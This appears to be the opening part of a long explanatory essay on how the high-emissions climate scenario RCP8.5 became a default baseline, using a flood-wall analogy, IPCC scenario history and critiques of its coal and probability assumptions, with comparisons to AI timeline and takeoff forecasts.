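# RCP8.5 as the default climate scenario, and whether the fastest AI forecasts should be the planning baseline for safety funding

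## What is a planning baseline, and how does it differ from a forecast or a worst case?

RCP8.5 is the highest of four climate scenarios that researchers published in 2011 to give climate models a common range of futures. They intended it as a high-end case, but many people came to treat it as the future the world was heading for. The scientists who now design such scenarios have judged the emissions of its successor implausible (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, 2026). Some people ask whether AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, is repeating the mistake by planning around the fastest forecasts of AI progress.

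The comparison depends on a few terms that people often use interchangeably. A town deciding how high to build a flood wall needs all of them.

### Scenarios, forecasts and baselines

Suppose the town's engineer describes a spring in which deep snow melts within a week, the dam upstream has to release water, and the river rises six metres. That description is a scenario. Its parts have to fit together, so a record snowmelt can't follow a winter without snow, but the engineer hasn't said how probable it is. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses the word the same way. *Annex I*, the glossary to its sixth assessment, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on coherent assumptions, and states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

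A forecast is a claim that events can prove wrong, such as "the river will pass four metres next spring". "There is a 10% chance that it will" is also a forecast, but to test it the town would have to score the engineer's forecasts over many springs.

Even specialists sometimes call scenarios forecasts. In September 2026 the journalist David Wallace-Wells and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather described the new emissions scenarios in the *New York Times* as a new round of "forecasts" from climate science. Roger Pielke Jr., a persistent critic of RCP8.5, objected in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that no such forecasts exist. Pielke is right about the word. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give their scenarios probabilities, because that would require subjective judgments that the research community doesn't share. But they include only scenarios with a non-negligible chance of happening, and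 they expect their highest and lowest cases to be less likely than the ones in between. So a scenario can carry a rough, unquantified judgment of likelihood without being a forecast.

A baseline is the future against which the town measures what the wall achieves. If floods would cost £2 million a year without the wall and £500,000 with it, the wall saves £1.5 million a year, and the £2 million is the baseline. The baseline needn't be probable, because the future without the wall is the right comparison even if the council is certain to build it. The IPCC (2014) described baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" for showing what emissions would be without further policy, and warned that they were not predictions. But a baseline must be accurate about the world without the wall. If the engineer assumes a six-metre flood every year, any wall will appear to be worth its cost.

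Calling a baseline "business as usual" adds the claim that things are heading there if nobody does anything new. For the town, that might mean assuming that the current rainfall trend, drainage rules, and rate of building on the flood plain all continue. For climate, the IPCC glossary uses the term for a scenario with no policies beyond those already in place and with social and economic patterns that follow recent trends. The glossary adds that researchers use the phrase less than they used to.

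One reason to be wary of the phrase "business as usual" is that its meaning changes as policies and technologies change. The MIT Climate Portal's *Climate Scenarios* points out that older business-as-usual scenarios included very few climate policies and missed the rise of wind and solar power. The vocabulary made this easy to overlook. In 2014 the IPCC noted that researchers used "baseline", "reference" and "no policy" interchangeably, and often "business as usual" too, although a world with no climate policy differs from one with no *further* climate policy once governments have passed some. Van Vuuren and colleagues now make the date explicit by basing their Medium scenario on policies frozen as of 2025. The phrase may not apply to AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* rejects any business-as-usual scenario, arguing that the systems people already have would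 transform society as they spread.

The planning baseline is the flood that the council assumes when it budgets for concrete, pumps and moving houses. Often nobody chooses it, and the council just uses the number that the last engineer left in the spreadsheet. A planning baseline is a fact about the organisation rather than the river, so an outsider can often infer it from the spending. It can also sensibly differ from what the organisation expects. A council that thinks a three-metre flood is the most likely in the next decade may build for five metres, because a wall built for three would give too little protection against larger floods.

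The proper use of a worst case is in a stress test, where the engineer takes the five-metre design and asks what a six-metre flood would do to it. Water might spill over the top while the wall stays up, or the wall might give way and send a wave through the school. The answer is useful even if a six-metre flood is unlikely. Problems start when the council budgets for a six-metre flood and then tells residents to expect one.

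### Most likely date, middle date

The wall has an arrival date of its own. Suppose the contractor gives honest odds for when it will be finished (the numbers are invented):

| Year after approval | Chance of finishing in that year | Chance of having finished by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 11% | 41% |
| 4 | 8% | 49% |
| 5 | 7% | 56% |
| 6–10 | 24% in all, at most 6% in any year | 80% |
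| 11–15 | 11% in all, about 2% a year | 91% |
| Later or never | 9% | – |

Year 2 is the mode, the single most likely year, but there is only a 30% chance that the wall will be standing by the end of it. The median, where the total probability passes 50%, falls in year 5. There is a 10% chance that the wall will be standing by the 10th percentile, which is the end of year 1, and a 90% chance by the 90th percentile, which falls in year 15. The span between these two dates is the 80% interval.

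The odds are skewed this way because good luck can save the contractor only a few months, while a bankruptcy or a lawsuit can delay the work by a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made the same point about AI in its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). A hardware breakthrough might bring advanced AI somewhat sooner, but firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay it by much more. The single most likely scenario is therefore faster than the middle of the range.

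Residents who hear "year 2" will start complaining in year 3. If the council first announces the mode and later the median, the local paper will report a three-year delay although nobody has changed their mind. Something close to this happened with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of very fast AI progress. The title year was the forecasters' mode at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with newer medians, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group conceded that it hadn't displayed its medians very prominently. There was also a real change, as the median of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026.

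Kokotajlo's own distribution looks a lot like the contractor's. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduces it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. This comes from someone with a reputation for expecting AI very soon. (A later update from the same group, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier.)

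Ord also breaks the distribution down by US presidential term, with 28% on arrival during the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after, and 24% on anything later. A planner who prepares only for the most likely term ignores 65% of the probability.

### What an emissions scenario feeds into

The engineer needs to know how high the river might run in 2080, and that number comes from the end of a long chain.

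The chain starts with assumptions about population, economic growth, trade and the cost of energy technologies. Integrated assessment models, which are simplified computer models of the economy, energy and land use, turn those assumptions into emissions for each year. The emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, which changes the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. The size of that change is the radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre. Climate models then calculate temperature, rainfall and sea level, and impact researchers use those results to estimate harvests, deaths from heat or river levels.

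The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the pathway's level of radiative forcing in 2100. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and "representative" means that each pathway is one of many routes to its forcing. The designers left out any story about how society would develop, so that other researchers could combine the same physical pathway with different stories. Researchers later added these stories in the shared socioeconomic pathways, or SSPs. In SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, the world grows rich quickly on fossil fuels.

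Assumptions pass down this chain more easily than doubts about them. A crop scientist who downloads rainfall projections for 2080 also gets someone else's assumptions about the future of coal, and may never have examined them. The process is also slow. In the last round, it took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the emissions data to the final climate runs, and Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that several of the projected years had already passed by then. Because the runs take a lot of computing, modelling groups can do only a few scenarios, and everyone who uses their results has to choose from those.

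The same emissions can produce quite different amounts of warming, depending on how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans absorb and how strongly the climate responds to the rest. The highest scenario in the new set has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, but given the uncertainty about the climate, warming could still pass 4°C by 2100, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers (IAMC). Similarly, the town's six-metre flood might come from extraordinary rain or from ordinary rain on ground that was already soaked, so ruling out extraordinary rain wouldn't rule out the flood.

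### When AI arrives, and how fast it moves afterwards

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Kokotajlo's dates above are for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Ord's median of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. These different definitions may explain part of the gap between the two medians.

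Takeoff speed is separate from the timeline and measures how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. For the town, the timeline is the day the river starts to rise, and the takeoff speed is how fast it then rises. The river could start rising tomorrow and take three weeks to reach the wall, or start in ten years and reach it in an hour.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) first estimates when AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, and then separately estimates how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that the second stage takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The remaining 40% covers a longer second stage or no superintelligence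 at all.

Many analysts nonetheless expect early arrival and fast takeoff to go together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and it will probably automate the faster of these feedback loops first. An early surge would then come mostly from software, while a late one would have to wait for factories. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive to find, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly after it arrives.

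In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. AI improves itself at least as explosively as in the group's earlier model, where each doubling of AI's boost to research took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before, in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those where AI masters coding by 2027. The modellers built in some of this correlation by linking the parameters for coding skill and research skill, so it isn't independent evidence. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the link holds. If AI arrives late, enormous amounts of computing power will have accumulated, and the first methods to work will probably use it wastefully. Better methods could then exploit all that hardware at once, and takeoff would be extremely fast.

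"The fast case" usually combines two predictions, one about the date and one about the speed, and a funder could accept either without the other.

### Three tests for a default

An organisation can ask whether the future it plans around is likely, whether it is useful to plan for, and whether it is honestly labelled.

We judge how likely a scenario is from forecasts and evidence. RCP8.5 was a poor picture of the expected future from the start because, as the MIT Climate Portal notes, it was at the very high end of the baselines that existed at the time.

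Forethought separates the probability of a timeline from the leverage of working on it, meaning how much good an effort does if that timeline turns out to be the real one. The value of an effort is the product of the two, added up over all the futures in which it helps. Suppose the town has money left for either pumps or sirens. A three-metre flood has a 50% chance, and in that flood the pumps would save 2 lives. A six-metre flood has a 5% chance, and in that flood the sirens would save 100. The pumps save 1 life on average (0.5 × 2) and the sirens save 5 (0.05 × 100), so the town should buy the sirens, even though the six-metre flood is unlikely. But if that flood would arrive too fast for most people to escape, and the sirens would save only 5 lives, their average drops to 0.25 and the pumps are the better choice. Severity alone therefore doesn't justify funding work on a scenario, because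 somebody also has to show that the money would help if it happened.

Honest labelling matters because other people act on what a planner says it expects. The council can build the wall for six metres and tell residents that it expects three. If it tells them that it expects six, farmers sell land they should have kept and insurers charge too much, even if six metres was the right height for the wall. Similarly, a funder that gives advanced AI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2028 might have good reason to spend most of its money on that possibility, but it would mislead the people it funds if it told them to expect advanced AI by then.

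## How did a high-end emissions scenario become the default?

Climate scientists were calling a scenario "business as usual" two decades before RCP8.5 existed. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, used four emissions scenarios. According to *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), one was a business-as-usual future and the other three assumed various climate policies. The business-as-usual case was more extreme than RCP8.5. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) reports that it had radiative forcing of 10 watts per square metre in 2100, with warming of 2.9 to 6.2°C above preindustrial levels.

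Pielke and the energy researcher Justin Ritchie trace the idea of a single baseline partly to cost-benefit analysis. In 1981 the Reagan administration ordered US agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations, which meant comparing a future with each regulation to one without it. Analysts treated the future without the regulation as a prediction of what would happen if the government did nothing, and climate researchers took up the practice.

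The IPCC's next set, in 1992, had six scenarios, which differed in population, economic growth and technology. None included climate policy. Users were explicitly advised to work with the full range. But many took a single high-emission scenario, IS92a, as their baseline, according to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. This happened well before anyone designed RCP8.5.

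### The decision not to name a best guess

About 50 researchers produced 40 scenarios for the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, again without any climate policy. They chose not to say which was most likely. They wrote that a single best guess or business-as-usual scenario was "neither desirable nor possible", because the future was inherently unpredictable and views about the odds would differ. They also emphasised four scenarios so that climate modellers couldn't pick a middle one and treat it as the forecast.

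The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought the scenarios should come with probabilities. In Pielke and Ritchie's account, he argued that policy analysts need them to judge how serious a projected impact is, and will have to work out their own if the experts don't supply any. It is hard to use the scenarios without assigning odds. Suppose a town's engineer gives the council four flood heights without odds, and nobody on the council studies rivers. If the council averages the damage from all four floods, it gives each a 25% chance, and if it reports the damage from the highest flood as the damage the town faces, it gives that flood a 100% chance.

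Other scientists on the project answered that nobody can assess the likelihood of a scenario a century ahead, and that assigning a probability would make the future look more predictable than it is. Their argument has some merit, because the outcome in 2100 can be observed only once, and too late to correct the people making the forecasts.

Some environmental groups had a different objection to the missing probabilities. The set included scenarios in which emissions fell modestly without any climate policy, and readers who weren't told how likely these were might conclude that climate change could partly solve itself.

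Users later supplied the odds themselves by picking one scenario and calling it business as usual, which fits Schneider's prediction. Official probabilities might still have been poor, but leaving them out clearly didn't stop people from assuming some.

### Four heating levels first, the stories later

By 2005 the scenarios from 2000 were ageing. Climate modellers would need new inputs by 2010 for the IPCC's fifth assessment, due in 2013 (Hausfather 2019, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*). Under the old procedure, each group, from those writing social storylines to those studying impacts, had to wait for the one before it to finish.

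To save time, researchers decided to pick four levels of radiative forcing first, so that climate modellers could start work at once while other teams worked out what kinds of society could produce each level. The modellers didn't have to wait because the climate responds to the level of forcing, whatever kind of society produces it. But until the other teams had done their work, nobody would know how easily the highest of the four levels could be reached.

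In 2006 the IPCC handed scenario development to the research community and kept only a coordinating role. More than 130 people met in the Dutch town of Noordwijkerhout in September 2007 to choose the pathways. The pathways were first called "benchmark concentration scenarios", according to a paper the IPCC considered after the meeting (IPCC, 2007).

The IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts, and Response* (2008) allowed 12 months to prepare the pathways, 24 months to run the climate models and develop the storylines in parallel, and 18 months to combine them. According to its preface, success was "by no means assured" because no institution existed to keep the disciplines in touch on such a tight schedule. The storylines came out in 2017, about five years late, so the fifth assessment and several years of research on impacts had to go ahead with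 the four pathways alone.

*How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026) calls the result a "plausibility vacuum" because, once the forcing levels were separated from any account of society, researchers had no way to ask whether a level was plausible. This slightly overstates the problem, since each pathway came from a published scenario with a full storyline, which the designers treated as evidence that the pathway was plausible. But they left the population and income figures out of the files that other researchers downloaded, because they expected the new storylines to replace those figures soon.

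### The world behind RCP8.5

The organisers reviewed 324 published scenarios and settled on four pathways, again an even number so that none would be the obvious middle. For the top of the range they chose a scenario from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world in which the population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Incomes grow slowly, to about $20,000 a head, and the gap between rich and poor countries narrows little. Countries trade little energy or technology and rely on domestic fuel, increasingly coal.

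Energy efficiency in this scenario improves by 0.5% a year, about half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. After a century, each dollar of output takes about 65% more energy than it would have at the historical rate. By 2100, annual greenhouse gas emissions are three times what they were in 2000.

Moss and colleagues wanted new scenarios partly because nearly a decade of new data had accumulated since the 2000 report. But Riahi and colleagues built RCP8.5 on a 2007 revision of A2, a scenario from that report. They moved the starting point to 2005, revised the short-term energy trends, and added detail on land use and air pollution. They kept most of the assumptions about people, resources and technology.

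According to its designers' figures, which Hausfather sets out, RCP8.5's forcing was around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the literature and around the 98th percentile of all published scenarios, including those with climate policy. About 40 scenarios reached a similar level, so it wasn't an isolated case. These percentiles rank RCP8.5 among the scenarios that research teams had chosen to write, sometimes to explore extremes, so they aren't probabilities. The chance of a future as bad as RCP8.5 could have been well below 10%, or above it if most teams had overlooked something.

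Detlef van Vuuren, who led the designers' overview of the four pathways, later gave Hausfather a reason to expect a forcing below 8.5. Several factors, such as population growth and coal use, have to come out high together to reach 8.5, while many more combinations lead to 6 or 7. If four independent factors each had a one-in-three chance of coming out high, all four would do so about once in 81 times. The real factors aren't independent, so the true odds would be less lopsided, but mixed outcomes would still be more common than extreme ones.

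The designers attached no likelihood or preference to any of the four pathways. Moss and colleagues also warned, in a passage Hausfather quotes, that RCP8.5 couldn't serve as the no-policy reference for the other three. Four teams had produced the pathways with different models and different assumptions about population, the economy and technology, so the differences between pathways didn't come from climate policy alone. If a council compared flood damage in a town with 12,000 houses and no flood wall to damage in a town with 9,000 houses and a wall, it would credit the wall with a difference partly due to there being 3,000 fewer houses.

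Researchers could validly measure climate policy against RCP8.5 by adding the policy to the same model and storyline, as Riahi and colleagues did in the paper that introduced the scenario. In their simulations, lowering forcing to 4.5 watts per square metre required avoiding about 60% of the century's carbon dioxide emissions, and lowering it to 2.6 required avoiding 87%. They noted that a different baseline would have led to different measures and costs. However, these variants were not the official RCP4.5 and RCP2.6 that climate modellers ran, which other teams had developed.

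### Why the label stuck

The 1992 and 2000 scenario sets each included several worlds without climate policy, but the new set included only one, RCP8.5. Researchers who wanted climate projections for a no-policy world therefore had to use it. RCP6.0 had emissions like those of some no-policy scenarios, but the model run behind it included climate policy. The names probably added to the confusion, because the numbers 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 make the scenarios look like the same world with more or less climate policy. Pielke lists the shared naming scheme among the causes.

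The scenario's designers, Riahi and colleagues, also used the phrase "business as usual". In their paper's conclusions, they described RCP8.5 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario" compared with the literature. They meant it was high even among business-as-usual scenarios, but a reader could just as easily think they meant that business as usual leads to high emissions. Elsewhere in the paper they called it a "relatively conservative" business-as-usual case, which is no clearer, because "conservative" can suggest a low estimate. Riahi told Hausfather he wished the paper had been clearer about what business as usual meant.

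Researchers disagreed about what a baseline is. According to *Scenarios*, scenario experts insist that any no-policy scenario can serve as a baseline and that none is more likely than the rest. Pielke and Ritchie define a baseline as the most likely future if nobody acts to change it. RCP8.5 was a good baseline by the experts' definition but a bad one by Pielke and Ritchie's. A modeller could write "baseline" in the first sense and an economist could read it in the second without either noticing.

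Climate modellers had a technical reason to prefer a strong scenario. Weather varies naturally from year to year, both in reality and in climate models, which makes a small effect of greenhouse gases hard to detect. Averaging many model runs reduces this noise, but only by the square root of the number of runs. A scenario with four times the effect of another therefore needs only a sixteenth as many runs to show it equally clearly, which saves a lot of supercomputer time. Impact researchers have a similar incentive. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, a post on a University of Hamburg blog, points out that most studies of the effects of climate change contrast a high scenario with a low one, and a wider gap makes the effect clearer.

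None of this requires the high scenario to be likely. But such studies often end with a number for crop losses or heat deaths in 2080, which is easy to mistake for a forecast.

Researchers also wanted to compare new results with old ones. When a new climate model gives a different answer from its predecessor, the easiest way to tell whether the model or the scenario is responsible is to keep the scenario the same. RCP8.5 was useful for this because it was close to the high scenarios of the 2000 report. High-end scenarios stayed similar as a result. Pielke and Ritchie find that the business-as-usual case of 1990 and the high scenario for the IPCC's sixth assessment, three decades later, both reach greenhouse gas concentrations of roughly 1,200 parts per million in 2100.

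RCP8.5, published in 2011, was based on a 2007 revision of the A2 storyline from 2000. Climate modellers ran it for the fifth assessment, and impact researchers used those runs for years afterwards, so a study published in 2020 could rest on assumptions about society from 2000. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 had probably become less likely since its publication, as countries adopted climate policies and solar and wind power became cheaper.

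The climate researcher Glen Peters told Hausfather that by 2019 almost no modellers still understood why the pathways and storylines had been developed.

Pielke adds that striking results suit journals, university press offices and reporters. That is plausible, but he gives no measure of how much it mattered, and the technical reasons alone could have made RCP8.5 popular. Pielke and Ritchie say that nobody needs to assume bad faith or a conspiracy.

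### The same number with a new story

The storylines finally arrived in 2017 and showed that no-policy scenarios ranged from 5.0 to 8.5 watts per square metre. Hausfather reports that the middle-of-the-road storyline led to about 6.5, and that only SSP5, the fossil-fuelled one of the five, could reach 8.5.

That combination became SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The two scenarios come from different models and describe very different societies. RCP8.5 has a crowded world that grows rich slowly, whereas in SSP5-8.5 the economy grows very fast and the population peaks around 2050, then falls back to about today's level by 2100. SSP5-8.5 also has around 20% higher carbon dioxide emissions at the end of the century and lower emissions of other greenhouse gases. The designers replaced almost everything except the forcing level, which suggests that they wanted to keep it. Pielke and Ritchie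 say that the designers did so for continuity and to meet the technical needs of climate modelling.

The new set gave modellers another no-policy scenario, at 7.0 watts, near the middle of the no-policy range, but they still gave SSP5-8.5 top priority in the runs for the sixth assessment. So the shortage of alternatives can explain how RCP8.5 became the default, but the strong signal and the wish for continuity probably did more to keep it there.

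Some researchers later combined the forcing of RCP8.5 with SSP3, a storyline about a poor and divided world. The storylines' developers had flagged that pairing as implausible, but Pielke finds it in dozens of published studies.

### How many papers used it

The available counts measure different things, and their methods are thin.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
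| Hausfather | Up to August 2019 | Papers calling RCP8.5 "business as usual"; no method given | Hundreds |
| Pielke and Ritchie | January 2020 to mid-June 2021 | Papers using RCP8.5, from Google Scholar | Almost 7,200 |
| Pielke and Ritchie | January 2020 to mid-June 2021 | Papers using SSP5-8.5, from Google Scholar | Nearly 1,500 |
| Pielke | January 2025 to mid-May 2026 | Articles published with RCP8.5; no method given | About 7,500 |

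The figures for RCP8.5 average about 14 papers a day in 2020–21 and 15 a day in 2025–26. If they are comparable, researchers were still using the scenario about as often some eight years after its replacement came out. But the figures are rough, and Pielke also gives a rate of about 20 a day for early 2020, which is hard to reconcile with 14 a day over the following year and a half.

The Google Scholar counts also don't show how many researchers took RCP8.5 for the expected future. A search finds papers that mention the term, whether they treat RCP8.5 as the world's likely path, run it alongside the other three RCPs as a severe case, or criticise it. The only count of papers that called it "business as usual" is Hausfather's "hundreds", and even if that is right, they were probably a minority.

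RCP8.5's share of scenario mentions in major official climate reports rose over the 2010s. By Pielke's count, it had about a third of the mentions in the IPCC's fifth assessment, not far from the 25% that an even split among the four pathways would give. Later in the decade, it had more than half in the US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment and nearly 60% in the IPCC's special report on the oceans and ice.

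Sources disagree on whether the IPCC itself called RCP8.5 business as usual. Pielke and Ritchie write that it did, against its own guidance, but they quote no passage where it does. Hausfather attributes the label to research papers published after the fifth assessment. By 2022 the IPCC had written, in a sentence that Climate Matters quotes, that high-end scenarios such as RCP8.5 are useful for exploring high-end risks but aren't typical business-as-usual projections and shouldn't be presented as such. This warning suggests that some people had been presenting them that way.

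In the US assessment published in 2018, officials did treat RCP8.5 as the path the world was on. According to Pielke, they used RCP8.5 as the reference and RCP4.5 as what successful climate policy would achieve, a comparison that Moss and colleagues had ruled out eight years earlier. This choice made policy appear to reduce forcing by 4 watts per square metre, from 8.5 to 4.5. The reduction would have been 2 if they had started from the 6.5 of the middle-of-the-road storyline, which was available by then.

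## How was RCP8.5 shown to be implausible, and was it always so?

In 2013 Justin Ritchie, who later wrote with Pielke about the history of climate scenarios, was a doctoral student looking for ideas for a class assignment. He noticed that in scenarios labelled "business as usual", the world's reliance on coal started to climb around 2040. Why it did so became the subject of his dissertation, according to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017).

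### Where the coal was supposed to come from

A world that reaches 8.5 watts per square metre burns about 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as it does today, though estimates vary. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), describe a fivefold increase, while the energy analyst Michael Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* (2026), estimates about seven times the 2015 level. To grow 6.5-fold in 75 years, coal use would have to rise 2.5% a year. By Liebreich's figures, it rose less than 10% over the decade to 2025, or under 1% a year.

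The modellers assumed that demand for energy would keep growing and that oil and gas couldn't keep up after the middle of the century. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, found that modellers customarily made up the difference with coal, which they treated as a "backstop", a supply so large that it never runs short. In RCP8.5, factories turn coal into liquid fuel for vehicles once oil runs low. Liebreich debated this in 2020 with Nico Bauer, a modeller at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and came away with the understanding that the models allowed no other way to power transport, even though electric car sales were already growing fast.

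The belief in a limitless coal supply rested on the ratio of the world's coal reserves to one year's production, which is the number of years the coal would last at the current rate. In the 1990s this ratio was 300 or more, according to Ritchie and Dowlatabadi. A rough calculation shows why that seemed to be enough. If coal use rises in a straight line from 1 unit a year to 6.5 units over 80 years, it averages 3.75 units a year and adds up to 300 units, which reserves worth 300 years of current use would just cover. With a third as much coal, the world would run out after about 41 years.

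Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that the estimates had in fact fallen by about that much. BloombergQuint reports that the old figures counted all the coal geologists had identified, not just the part people might be able to extract. Estimates of technically and economically recoverable coal had dropped by two-thirds since the 1990s, according to a summary of the research in the Post Carbon Institute's *Coal Is a Dinosaur and so is the growth economy* (2017).

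In a second paper, *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) criticised "learning by extracting", the economic theory behind the old figures. It holds that miners get better with experience, so coal too deep or too thin to mine profitably today becomes profitable later. Modellers relied on this theory although nobody had properly tested it. Prices gave it little support, since they note that both the consumption and the market price of hard coal had doubled since 1990. This doesn't refute the theory, because growing demand could have raised the price even while mining became more productive. They concluded that researchers and policy assessments should stop emphasising RCP8.5.

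A weakness of the supply argument is that reserves, the deposits companies can extract at current prices with current technology, grow when prices rise or technology improves. Resources also include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that even the highest of their new scenarios burns considerably more fossil fuel than the world's total reserves, though considerably less than its estimated resources. If exceeding today's reserves made a scenario implausible, this new one would be implausible too.

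The better objection to RCP8.5 is economic. People would have to keep paying for coal that was increasingly hard to extract, and for plants to turn it into petrol, for the rest of the century even though cheaper alternatives were available.

### What the energy agencies expected

In *Nature* in January 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters compared RCP8.5 with the International Energy Agency's projections of emissions under existing and announced policies. Emissions grew slowly or levelled off in those projections but kept climbing in RCP8.5. This argument didn't depend on how much coal is in the ground. They estimated that current policies put the world on course for about 3°C of warming by 2100, rather than the nearly 5°C of RCP8.5, and asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

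The agency's projections covered only the next two decades, and much of the coal in RCP8.5 comes later. The comparison therefore showed that the world was leaving RCP8.5's path, but it couldn't rule out a later return.

### The defence from past emissions

That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5's. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were still "highly plausible".

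Hausfather and Peters replied that the 1% match came from two errors that cancelled out. RCP8.5 had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from land use, such as clearing forests. If a scenario predicts 100 units from fossil fuels and 10 from land, and the real figures are 95 and 15, both totals are 110 and the scenario looks perfect. But nearly all the later growth in RCP8.5 comes from fossil fuels, the part it had already overestimated.

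The match would be weak evidence even without this problem. All four pathways start from the same historical emissions in 2005 and take time to separate, so total emissions over the first 15 years mostly reflect that shared starting point. The outcome in 2100 depends on whether emissions growth is speeding up or slowing down, and Liebreich notes that it was slowing in the real world while it soared in RCP8.5.

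Schwalm and colleagues had a better point about time horizons. A scenario that is badly wrong about 2100 can still be adequate for 2040. A bank that writes 30-year mortgages, for example, needs to know about 2050, and coal use in 2090 makes no difference to it. *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, a summary from their own institute, the Woodwell Climate Research Center, argues that focusing on the distant future distorts the debate.

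However, their mid-century claim also depended on natural sources of carbon that the models had left out, such as thawing permafrost. ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*, a summary by a network that studies the world's ice, explains that policies alone would put emissions between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 from 2030 to 2050. The authors expected the extra carbon to bring the outcome closer to RCP8.5. If so, RCP8.5 might give a reasonable temperature even though it is wrong about the fuel people burn.

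### Five per cent or thirty-five?

In 2019, Hausfather cited two estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood. One gave it about a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. The other gave a 35% chance that the world would exceed it.

The 5% comes from an expert survey in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019). For the first of their three studies, the researchers recruited 44 specialists at a 2016 workshop in Venice. They divided the possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked each specialist, for all 15 pairs of ranges, how much more likely one was than the other. They turned these answers into a probability distribution, which the specialist could then adjust. People find it easier to compare two outcomes than to assign a probability to one, and the method also stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%.

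The researchers excluded six people whose answers were too inconsistent. Among the rest, the typical specialist's median estimate of emissions in 2100 was about 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5.

The 35% comes from *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, a 2018 study by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus. They were mainly studying growth, and estimated that world income per head would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1% a year for 90 years, incomes rise 6.5-fold. At 3.2%, one standard deviation higher, they rise 17-fold. If emissions follow income, as they do in many climate-economy models, this much uncertainty about growth leaves a large chance of extremely high emissions.

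| Study | Quantity in 2100 | Climate policy | Main source of uncertainty | Chance of reaching or passing the 8.5 scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Annual emissions | Mild at best | Experts' overall judgment | About 5% |
| Christensen and colleagues | Concentration in the air | No new policy | Economic growth | Over 35% |

The estimates differ mostly because the researchers allowed different things to vary. The specialists could consider everything they knew, including the falling price of solar panels. Christensen and colleagues allowed growth to vary widely but took the link between growth and emissions from existing models. A world with 17 times today's income might well burn more coal, but it could also afford to replace every coal plant. The 35% is much better evidence of how little anyone knows about economic growth than of future coal use.

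The 5% figure also has problems. Two-thirds of the specialists who gave their background had worked on the SSP scenarios, and the researchers showed all the specialists the SSPs' emissions on every page. This may have anchored their answers to the scenarios they were judging. The instructions also asked them to assume policies that were "mild, at best", which isn't quite the same as no policy.

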